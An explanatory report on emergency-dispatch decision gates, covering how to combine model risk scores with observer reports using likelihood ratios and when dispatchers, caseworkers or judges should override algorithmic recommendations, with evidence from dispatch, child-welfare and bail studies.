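A service that borrows a threshold from another field should check whether that threshold already allows for the cry-wolf effect. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models how recent hits and false alarms affect trust in flood warnings, notes that the thresholds used for real weather warnings make sense only if they take the cry-wolf effect into account. Adding K to such a threshold would count the effect twice.

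A service can estimate the fall in compliance from its own log by comparing how often and how quickly people act on alerts after weeks with many false alarms and after weeks with few. It should compare periods with similar workloads, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of a heavy workload for distrust of the alerts. If a long enough record shows no difference, K should be close to zero, and raising the threshold as a precaution would only add misses.

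## Combining the score with an observer's report

Unlike a change of threshold, a report from a person with their own view of the site can reduce both misses and false alarms if the gate weights it correctly. The correct weight is the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is when the event is real than when it is not.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an observer reports 80% of real events and mistakenly reports an event in 10% of non-events. Take 1,000 cases that each score 10%, so that 100 are real and 900 are not. The observer reports an event in 80 of the real cases and 90 of the others, so 80 of the 170 positive reports, or 47%, are right. In the remaining 830 cases, the observer looks and reports nothing wrong, but 20 of them, or 2.4%, are real.

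A gate can get the same answers for any score in four steps:

1. Turn the score p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). A score of 10% becomes 0.111.
2. Multiply by the report's likelihood ratio. For a positive report this is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. For a negative report it is 20% ÷ 90%, or 0.22.
3. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. The positive report gives 47% and the negative one 2.4%.
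4. Compare the probability with the site's threshold.

At the 50 km site, where the threshold is 12.5%, a score of 10% is too low to send a crew by itself, but a positive report raises the probability to 47% and justifies the trip. At the 150 km site, 47% is still below the 50% threshold. At the 10 km site, the score alone is high enough to send a crew, but a negative report stops the dispatch.

The method needs a calibrated score, because any error in the score's odds carries over in full to the combined odds.

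### A table for the operator

Nobody should have to do this arithmetic during an emergency. For each site and kind of report, dividing the odds at the site's threshold by the report's likelihood ratio gives the score a case needs with that report.

| Distance to site | Positive report | No report | Report of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.8% | 6% | 22% |
| 50 km | 1.8% | 12.5% | 39% |
| 150 km | 11% | 50% | 82% |

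The operator finds the row and column and sends a crew if the score is higher than the number in that cell. A report can change the decision only when the score lies between the first and last numbers in a row. At the 10 km site, a case that scores 30% gets a crew whatever the observer reports, so the operator has no reason to wait for the report.

The service has to recalculate a row whenever its costs change. On the windy day that raised the farthest site's threshold to 60%, the row for that site became 16%, 60% and 87%.

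### Requiring both signals or accepting either

Some services use simpler rules. Some send a crew only if the model and the observer both raise the alarm, and others send one if either does. The table below applies both signals to the 10,000 cases from the first section, where the model flags 85% of real events and 3% of non-events. It treats the observer's errors as independent of the model's.

| Model | Observer | Cases | Real events | Share real |
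|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reports an event | 98 | 68 | 70% |
| Alert | Reports nothing | 284 | 17 | 6.0% |
| No alert | Reports an event | 972 | 12 | 1.2% |
| No alert | Reports nothing | 8,646 | 3 | 0.03% |

Requiring both signals catches 68% of real events, and about 70% of the alerts are real. Accepting either catches 97%, but only about 7% of the alerts are real, and crews make 1,354 runs instead of 98.

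The last column also shows which of the simple rules is best for each value of C/B. Accepting either signal is best only if C/B is below 1.2%, because the rule sends crews to 972 cases of which 1.2% are real. Between 1.2% and 6.0%, following the model alone is best, and above 6.0%, requiring both signals is best. The 10 km site has a threshold of 6%, so the observer's veto makes almost no difference there on average.

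Both rules discard the size of the score. If a case at the 10 km site scores 60% and the observer reports nothing, the combined probability is 25%, and a crew should go, but requiring both signals would hold it. If a case scores 0.1% and the observer reports an event, the combined probability is only 0.8%, yet accepting either signal would send a crew. The three-column table handles both cases correctly with no extra equipment.

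### When an observer's word is enough

Some gates let an observer trigger a response whatever the score. This treats a positive report as proof of an event, which means giving it an infinite likelihood ratio in the odds calculation. Suppose a case at the 50 km site scores 0.5% and the usual observer reports an event. The combined probability is only 3.9%, so the run costs 800 and prevents an average loss of 247.

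An unconditional power to hold has the same fault in reverse. At the 10 km site, a case that scores 80% still has a 47% chance of being real after a negative report, so holding it gives up an average net benefit of about 3,300.

Giving an observer the power to send is defensible when their false reports are so rare that a positive report would lift even the lowest-scoring cases over the threshold. For a case that scores 0.1%, the report's likelihood ratio must be at least 64 at the 10 km site, 143 at the 50 km site and about 1,000 at the 150 km site. An observer who reports 80% of real events would meet the 10 km requirement if they falsely reported no more than 1.25% of non-events, and the 150 km requirement if they falsely reported no more than 0.08%. A worker standing next to a burning pump probably meets all three requirements, unlike someone who heard a bang two streets away.

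A low score also deserves little weight when the model had no usable input, for example because the sensor was off. The gate should then start from the base rate. If that is 1%, a positive report from the usual observer raises the probability to 7.5%, which is enough to dispatch at the 10 km site but not at the other two.

A service may also promise the public that it will answer every report of a certain kind, if it accepts the extra empty runs. The next section covers how well people use overrides in practice.

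### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by 8 is correct only if the report adds evidence that the score doesn't already contain. More exactly, among real events, the observer's chance of making a report must not depend on the score, and the same must be true among non-events. Dispatch systems easily break this condition.

Showing the observer the alert first can make the report less informative. A camera reviewer who knows that the model has flagged a site may mistake mist for smoke. Suppose that, with the alert on the screen, the reviewer reports an event in 90% of cases with a real event and 30% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 3, so a report of an event raises a score of 10% to 25% instead of 47%.

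At the 50 km site, a crew should go whether the ratio is 8 or 3, but using the wrong ratio does harm at other scores. With a ratio of 8, a case that scores 15% at the 150 km site appears to reach 59%, so the gate sends a crew. With the correct ratio of 3, it reaches only 35%, and the service loses an average of about 490 per run. With a ratio of 3 and a positive report, the scores needed to send a crew are 2.1%, 4.5% and 25% at the three sites.

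The other way is for the model to read the observer's words. If a caller says "I can smell gas", a model that works from the transcript raises its score. If the call-taker then ticks a box for "caller reports gas" and the gate multiplies the odds by 8, the same sentence has counted twice. The correct ratio for words the model has already read is 1. The call-taker can still add evidence that isn't in the transcript, such as a hissing noise in the background.

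*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error from counting a repeated flag as independent evidence can be when events are rare. In its example, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the doctor only repeats the AI system's flag, the probability stays at 6.5%.

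People tend to treat overlapping evidence as independent, which economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model a person who does this and measure overlap as the share of the AI system's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, even a weak system improves the person's decisions. At intermediate overlap, a weak system makes them worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, it is always better to have the person or the system decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model, not observed decisions, but they give a service a reason to have software combine the evidence rather than leave that to a dispatcher's judgement.

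An observer with no separate source of information adds very little. If a reviewer sees only the model's score and a summary the model wrote, the reviewer's report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes to an automated system's outcomes. They find that the contribution is often low even when the person has major functions, and they call broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading.

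A service often doesn't know how much two sources overlap. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can safely use an AI system of uncertain quality. A person who knew exactly how the system's predictions relate to the truth and to their own predictions would benefit from any new information the system provided. Without that knowledge, the person can be sure of a gain if the system is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to coincide with theirs.

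If the errors do tend to coincide, a gain is guaranteed only when

shared error < δ × v

The shared error is the highest plausible covariance (a measure of how much two quantities move together) between the system's errors and the person's. δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the system's signal and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's signal that is error. With δ at 0.5 and v at 40%, the shared error must be below 0.2 for the guarantee to hold. A more skilled person has a lower v, so a smaller shared error is enough to remove the guarantee.

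Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. A language model and a call-taker assessing the same call may well make the same mistakes.

The simplest protection is to record the observer's answer before showing them the score. The service should also keep a list of the model's inputs so that nobody enters the same words again. If the observer has to see the alert first, the service can estimate the ratio from past cases in which observers also saw the alert first, preferably with separate estimates for high and low scores.

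### Estimating an observer's reliability

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both the share of real events that the observer reports and the share of non-events that the observer reports as real. The share of the observer's reports that prove correct can't replace these two rates.

Most observers have too few cases to estimate either rate reliably. Suppose a new observer has reported all four real events at a site and none of six non-events. The likelihood ratio from this record alone is infinite. A safer estimate starts with the average observer's rates and adjusts them gradually as the new observer's cases accumulate. If the service counts the average as ten real events (eight reported) and ten non-events (one reported), the new observer's rates are 12 out of 14 and 1 out of 16, and the ratio is about 14. If the observer had reported two of the six non-events, the ratio would be about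 4.6.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use the same approach for people who label images. They found that ten labelled images could be enough for an effective combination. A service would learn far less from ten dispatch cases, because with a base rate of 1% there is a 90% chance that none of them is real. Even with 100 non-events, an observed false-report rate of 10% could reflect a true rate from about 4% to 16%. If the observer reports 80% of real events, the ratio of that rate to the false-report rate could then be between 5 and 20.

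Services can do better by grouping observers, for example into site staff, trained volunteers and passers-by. They should also separate reports by content, since "I can see flames" and "I can smell something" need different ratios. A single ratio for both would give too little weight to the first and too much to the second.

A service that never sends a crew after a negative report also won't learn how many of those reports were wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues also have a method that estimates a person's reliability without knowing the true answers, based on how the person's labels agree with the model's probabilities. The method assumes that the two are independent, so an observer who copies the model could look highly reliable.

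### Hoaxes and repeated callers

Hoaxes limit how much any anonymous report can count, however detailed it is. Suppose callers describe flames in 80% of real fires and mistakenly describe them in 0.1% of non-events. Without hoaxes, the likelihood ratio would be 800. If hoaxers describe flames in another 1% of non-events, the ratio falls to about 73. Hoaxers can also learn which words trigger a response, so a ratio based on past honest callers may be far too high when the caller is lying.

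Several callers can rule out a lone hoaxer, but they can all make the same mistake. If two callers' reports were independent and each had a ratio of 8, together they would multiply the odds by 64. But if 6% of non-events are loud fireworks that everyone takes for gunfire, and the remaining false reports are individual mistakes, two reports of gunfire multiply the odds by only about 10. Ten calls about one bang are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so a service should estimate the ratio for "several callers" from its log.

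Ten calls from the same person should count as one report. A person who calls constantly also has a low likelihood ratio. If they report 80% of real events and 60% of non-events, a call from them multiplies the odds of a real event by only about 1.3. The gate should then rely mainly on the score. This is safer than blocking the caller, because their next call may be about a real emergency.

### No report and a report of nothing

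A missing report may mean only that nobody was there. Software that stores missing and negative reports alike as "not confirmed" will treat an empty site as if somebody had looked and seen nothing wrong. At the 10 km site, this mistake would lower a case's score from 10% to 2.4%, and the gate would hold it even though sending a crew would have been worth an average of 320 after costs.

NOAA's *Severe Weather Data Inventory (SWDI)*, a US government archive, similarly warns users not to take missing data for a place and time as a sign that no severe weather occurred there.

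Silence gives some information if people would normally have called. Suppose someone at a busy site calls about 60% of real events and 5% of non-events. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.42, which lowers a score of 10% to 4.5%. At an empty site at night, the ratio is close to 1, so silence should not change the score. If the event can cut the phone line, silence from someone who normally checks in may raise the odds. The form for observers or call-takers therefore needs at least three answers: saw an event, looked and saw nothing, and could not look.

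### Methods that learn the combination

The odds calculation is a special case of a method that Kerrigan and colleagues developed for any number of categories. It uses a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a person gives each answer when each category is correct. For each category, the method multiplies the model's calibrated probability by how often the person gives the answer they reported when that category is correct. It then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. With two categories, real and not real, this is the same as multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio.

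In one of their examples, a person labels a distorted picture of a bear as a dog, while the model's calibrated probability for a bear is 78%. The combined probability for a bear is still 74%, because the person's label isn't reliable enough to overturn the model's prediction. The next table gives error rates from two sets of images.

| Images | Person alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
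| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H (distorted photographs) | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The combination beat the person alone, even though the model was worse than the person on both sets. The people had labelled the images without the model's help, and their errors and the model's appeared to be only weakly dependent.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, tested the method further by varying how well calibrated the model was. On the distorted photographs, where people and the model worked from the same picture, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions. If the model has already extracted everything useful from a picture, a person looking at it adds nothing, but the formula still multiplies the two sets of probabilities and makes the combined prediction too extreme.

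They ran a second test on skin lesions with simulated people. When the simulated person had only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, and the model had only the image, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. But when both used only the image, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated model. This suggests that, in dispatch, a better camera model could make the combined decision worse if the observer watches the same camera. A service should re-estimate the ratio after each model update.

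Another option is to train a second model on past scores, reports and outcomes. A logistic regression can learn that a report should have a ratio of 3 instead of 8 without anyone working out why. Kerrigan and colleagues found that this approach sometimes gave slightly lower error rates than their own method but needed far more labelled data, which is a serious drawback when real events are rare.

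Learning to defer instead assigns each case to either the person or the model, which then decides alone. This saves effort when the model can settle most cases. But the system has to predict where the person will do better, and Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can't do this fully when the person has information the system lacks. A site worker who can smell gas is valuable because they have such information. Combining the model's score with the worker's report avoids this problem because the calculation includes the report whether or not the system expected it to help. None of the studies here tests these methods on live dispatch, and images have clear right answers that many incidents lack.

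### Storm spotters and tornado warnings

US weather forecasters have combined instruments with observers' reports for decades. Radar shows rotation inside a storm but usually not the tornado itself, so forecasters also use spotters on the ground. The National Weather Service's *SKYWARN* (2022) describes a network of more than 300,000 trained volunteers whose reports can confirm what the instruments detect.

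Bentley, Thompson and colleagues examined 6,881 warnings in *An Analysis of 2016–18 Tornadoes and National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. Forecasters had marked 1,205 of the warnings as confirmed, based on either a report or radar signs of flying debris. A tornado occurred during 68% of the confirmed warnings, compared with 31% of all warnings.

Many of the confirmed warnings that failed began with a correct report of a tornado, but it ended before the warning took effect or before the tornado reached the warned area. To separate these from mistaken reports, the researchers looked for any tornado within 10 miles and 30 minutes. They found none for 17% of the confirmed warnings that relied on people's reports. The share was 13% for trained spotters (including storm chasers and the service's own staff), about 22% for both the public and emergency managers, and 27% for law enforcement.

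Bentley and colleagues suspect that forecasters give extra weight to reports from police and emergency managers because of their authority. Many of those reports are second-hand, so an officer who passes on a caller's account may be mistaken for a new witness. The researchers recommend closer scrutiny of reports that neither the radar nor the surrounding weather supports.

The 13% is the share of used reports that were wrong. It can't go directly into the odds calculation because forecasters had already chosen which reports to believe, often with radar evidence available. A likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often spotters report a tornado when a storm hasn't produced one.

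Even so, the researchers' advice has the same structure as the three-column table. When radar shows rotation of at least 30 knots and the surrounding weather favours tornadoes, forecasters should strongly consider a warning, even without a report. When the rotation is weaker and broad and the surrounding weather is unfavourable, they should avoid one unless there is a credible report or a sign of debris.

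Bentley and colleagues estimate that the first change would add about 292 warnings a year and catch 109 more tornadoes, so about 37% of the extra warnings would be right. This assumes that forecasters could issue each warning as soon as the rotation reached 30 knots, which they often can't. The second change would remove about 124 warnings a year and miss 17 more tornadoes, so about 14% of the removed warnings would have been right, although some of those storms probably strengthened later and could still have received a warning. Given these estimates, both changes make sense if the threshold is between 14% and 37%.

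## When a person should overrule the score

An override replaces the gate's decision whatever the probability, whereas an observer's report only changes the probability the gate uses. Services need overrides because no gate has every relevant fact. A dispatcher may know that a technician is testing the sensor, or that a caller's line went dead mid-sentence. But people also overrule good scores for bad reasons, and in some studies they did so more often than not.

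### Overriding to send and overriding to hold

A person can override the gate by sending a crew when it would hold, or by holding a crew when it would send. At the 10 km site, wrongly sending a crew wastes a run costing 480, while wrongly holding one gives up a response worth 7,520 after costs. At the 150 km site, either mistake costs 1,600.

The same success rate can therefore be good for one kind of override and bad for the other. Suppose a dispatcher at the 10 km site overrides the gate 100 times to send a run and 100 times to hold one, and 10 of the cases in each group are real. The 100 extra runs cost 48,000 and prevent losses of 80,000, so the service gains 32,000 even though 90 of the runs found nothing. The 100 holds save 48,000 but allow losses of 80,000, so the service loses 32,000 even though the dispatcher was right 90 times.

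The site's threshold is the break-even point for overrides in both directions. At the 10 km site, overriding the score to send is worthwhile if more than 6% of those cases are real, and overriding it to hold is worthwhile if fewer than 6% are.

What the person knows also matters. A dispatcher who can hear gas escaping adds evidence, but one who rereads the sensor model's readings helps only if they interpret them better than the model does. A person may also know whether sending a crew would help. If a bridge on the road to the 150 km site has collapsed, the crew can't prevent any damage there and should stay at base, however high the score.

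### The Copenhagen trial

The closest evidence for emergency dispatch is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). Software transcribed emergency calls in Copenhagen as they happened, and a model estimated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. If the estimate passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The model used only the conversation and gave no explanation for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

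From September 2018 to December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them. Overloaded servers kept it from processing another quarter of the calls. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 flagged calls to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alerts for only one group. They could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The researchers used a national registry to identify the real arrests, of which 654 remained after further exclusions.

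Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert had appeared some 20 seconds earlier. They began giving CPR instructions in 65% of calls with the alert and 62% without it, also not a significant difference.

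The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a 10-point improvement, because the model had beaten dispatchers by that much in an earlier study. But the trial compared only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a modest one.

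The next table compares the model with dispatchers over all the calls it processed, 1,110 of which were confirmed arrests.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The dispatchers' 77.5% is much lower than the 90.5% above because it includes arrests the model did not flag. The two figures don't cover exactly the same calls, but the gap suggests that dispatchers did badly on the arrests the model missed. This is likely when both work from the same conversation.

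If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac responses to patients who were not in arrest, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%.

In the study by Blomberg and colleagues, the dispatchers' doubts about alerts were informative. Of the 1,573 alerts in this calculation that they did not treat as an arrest, only 3.4% were real, compared with 17.8% of all alerts. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and suggest more training and a more specific model. But obeying every alert would be worthwhile only if C/B is below 3.4%.

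It may well be that low. Many of these patients may have been due an ambulance anyway, in which case C is only the cost of upgrading the response. If recognition had saved one in ten of the 54 patients, there would have been about 280 upgraded responses for each life saved. The trial didn't measure survival, so it can't show whether the dispatchers held back too often.

A dispatcher who overrides a cardiac arrest alert because the patient is "still breathing" may be making the most common mistake in these calls. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviews 62 studies of how call-takers recognise arrests, and the barriers those studies describe most often concern the patient's breathing. Between 30% and 60% of patients gasp or snore in a way that callers and call-takers often mistake for normal breathing.

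The trial is almost six years old, and there is little sign of a follow-up. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2024 and found only one randomised trial on recognising cardiac arrests, which tested machine-learning alerts and found no difference. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

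### Trusting a model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a false alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system, often after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person.

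*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises earlier research on automation bias and algorithm aversion. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on a system, while having to answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Giving people some control over a system's output reduces aversion. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosing something already happening, such as a fault in a cockpit, whereas most studies of aversion involve forecasts, such as how well a student will do.

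The Copenhagen dispatchers disregarded many alerts, although time pressure might seem to make automation bias a greater danger than aversion to the model. Disregarding alerts wasn't necessarily a sign of aversion, because about four in five were false and the dispatchers were fairly good at telling which. An override rate alone can't show whether people trust a model too much or too little.

### Child-welfare workers with wrong scores

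De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happens when the score is faulty. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to "screen in", which means a social worker will visit the family. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each call. The score was calculated from government records and estimated the risk of harmful events such as the child's removal from home. A high enough risk of removal also produced a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a call with this label.

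Because of a software fault, some records went into the calculation as zeros, and workers saw wrong scores for some families. Most errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers screened in 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The findings from visits supported these decisions. The county opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores whom workers had screened in, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

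Except at the highest scores, workers were not noticeably less likely to order a visit when the displayed score was too high. The evidence is therefore stronger for overriding a score to send someone than for overriding it to hold a dispatch.

These workers had evidence that the faulty score lacked, because they heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed, and newer staff might not have the same skill. The study mostly evaluates the workers' decisions against the corrected score, which can also be wrong, so a visit ordered after a mistaken label may still have been right for some other reason.

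*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers decided which reported families to investigate, and for a randomly chosen group of families they could consult a score for the risk of removal to foster care. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

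Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led them to look at facts it did not include, such as a recent change in the family. They did not simply investigate more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the workers considered whether a visit would help, as well as the risk. In dispatch terms, the workers supplied an estimate of B alongside the score's estimate of the probability.

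This is good evidence for giving workers a score. The evidence for having workers review the score, rather than letting it decide alone, is weaker because legal and practical constraints kept the researchers from testing a group with no human review. They estimated how such a group would have done and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

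*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found the opposite result in the bail courts of a large US city, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention.

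A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, regardless of skill. So the researchers compared each judge with an imaginary one who released the same share of defendants but always chose those with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar cases that went to more lenient judges. They could do this because the court assigned judges more or less at random.

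Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than releasing people at random would have.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, so a low override rate was not a sign of skill. They seem to have done better by using information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while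 on release. A dispatcher who sends a crew to every alert in the week after a bad miss reacts the same way.

The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that listed the algorithm's inputs and some other details. The judges therefore had much less independent evidence than a worker who has just spoken to a caller. This may explain much of the difference between the bail and child-welfare results, although the two fields differ in many other ways. The study also combines overrides to release with overrides to detain, so it doesn't show whether mistaken releases or mistaken detentions did more of the harm.

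Public pressure does not seem to improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

The wording on the screen can also affect decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Showing "hold recommended" beside a score may likewise give the dispatcher an excuse to hold, even though it adds no evidence.

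### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The pooled results are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

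| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64. A centre can therefore expect to improve if it adds a score to its dispatchers' judgement, but if the score is already more accurate than the dispatchers, letting them override it can be expected to give worse results than using the score alone.

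In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. In one set of experiments, people judging bird photographs alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

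Showing people an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference. So if a supplier promises that dispatchers will override wisely because the screen explains each score, that claim needs its own evidence.

Most of these experiments took place in artificial settings, and their results varied widely. It may also be unclear whether the model or the dispatcher is better. In Copenhagen the model was more sensitive but less specific than the dispatchers. Replacing their judgement with the model's would have found about 83 more arrests and raised roughly 3,700 more false alarms, or about 44 for each extra arrest found, so the model was better only if C/B was below about 2%.

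### Choosing the cases that a person decides

A service can also decide in advance which cases go to a person. Pollack and colleagues, whose kidney study was an earlier example of a cost-based threshold, tested a way to do this in October 2026. Two simple models each estimate a range for the probability that someone will accept a kidney if it is offered in the normal order. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the model chooses an action. Otherwise, it abstains. The system sends a kidney for review when both models abstain or when they choose opposite actions.

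Among 21,574 test kidneys, the two models agreed on an action for 79.4%, and only one of them chose an action for another 14.2%. The system referred the remaining 6.5% for review, but a more complex model using the same donor data took the place of a human reviewer. It was correct in about 70% of these cases. The study therefore shows how many cases such a rule would leave for people, but not how well people would decide them.

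The hardest cases were kidneys where only one simple model chose an action, and the system did not pass these to a person. The complex model was right on about 65% of them, and the system itself on only 57% to 61%. A service that copies the method should consider sending these cases to a person too, which would raise the share for review to about 21%.

The width of the range matters more than how close the score is to the threshold. At the 10 km site, if the true probability is certain to be between 5% and 7%, the wrong decision costs at most 80 on average, so a dispatcher's time is probably better spent elsewhere. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, a wrong hold could cost 1,920. Even then, a review will reduce the uncertainty only if the reviewer can find out more.

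Pollack and colleagues also tried overruling rules instead of individual cases. They had a language model compare the 113 rules behind the system's decisions with medical literature. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and reversing 8. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can do better than past refusals imply. The exercise was exploratory, but an expert can check 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 kidneys. A dispatch service could review its gate's rules in the same way.

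### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies that require a person to supervise an algorithm's decisions. Green argued that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can do this, and that the evidence mostly shows they can't. He also argued that the requirement does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the supplier blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

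The bail study and the meta-analysis support the first part of this argument. The Copenhagen dispatchers were also nominally in charge of a model, and its alerts made no measurable difference to what they did. If a call centre had bought that model and announced that trained staff would review every alert, the public would not have learned whether patients were better off.

The child-welfare studies are the best evidence that human oversight can help. Workers in Allegheny County partly made up for a software fault that would have directly affected automatic decisions. In the later trial, workers who were given a score achieved better results for children than workers who weren't, and probably better results than the score would have achieved alone. People can supervise an algorithm when they have independent evidence and time to use it, so the failures elsewhere don't show that oversight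 is always useless.

Another reason for human oversight is that someone who loses out from a decision may reasonably want a person to hear their objection and answer for the result, even if that person predicts no better than the model. But that person needs the authority and time to reconsider the decision, and a dispatcher with ten seconds to accept or reject an alert has neither.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. That is a reasonable standard for a dispatch gate. Having a human make the final decision doesn't show that the oversight works, so a buyer or regulator should ask how often people have changed the gate's decisions and how those cases turned out.

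### Who may override, and in which direction

Because one mistake does more harm than the other, overriding the score should probably be easier in one direction. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to screen out a call with the mandatory label, but not to screen in a call with a low score. Workers still had discretion under this rule, since they screened out about a third of the labelled calls.

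At the 10 km site, a mistaken hold costs almost 16 times as much as a mistaken run, so one dispatcher should be able to overrule the score to send a crew, but overruling it to hold a crew should require a second person's agreement. At the 150 km site, the two mistakes cost the same, so this reason for treating the two overrides differently no longer applies. If the crew is the last one available, sending it against the score may also require a second person's agreement.

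Police responses need more care. Adding the extra harm of 1,000 used earlier for sending armed officers to a false alarm brings the total harm of a mistaken run to the 10 km site to 1,480. This makes the case for letting one person dispatch police on a hunch much weaker.

The next table sets out conditions for each direction.

| | Override to send | Override to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the event | The person has a credible report that the gate has not used | The person has direct evidence that nothing is wrong, such as a clear view of the whole site |
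| Evidence about costs | The possible loss is much larger than the gate assumes, for example because people are trapped | The crew can't arrive in time to help, or a more urgent call needs it |
| Evidence about the model | A sensor or data feed has failed, so the low score means little | A known fault or a test caused the alert |
| Not enough alone | The last miss was a bad one | The score seems too high, or the last few alerts were false |

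To justify a dispatch, a credible report only has to raise the probability above the site's threshold. The table in the previous section shows the score a case needs for that. Justifying a hold takes stronger evidence near the base, because the probability must fall below 6%. When a person has doubts but no evidence, a quick check is usually better than an override in either direction.

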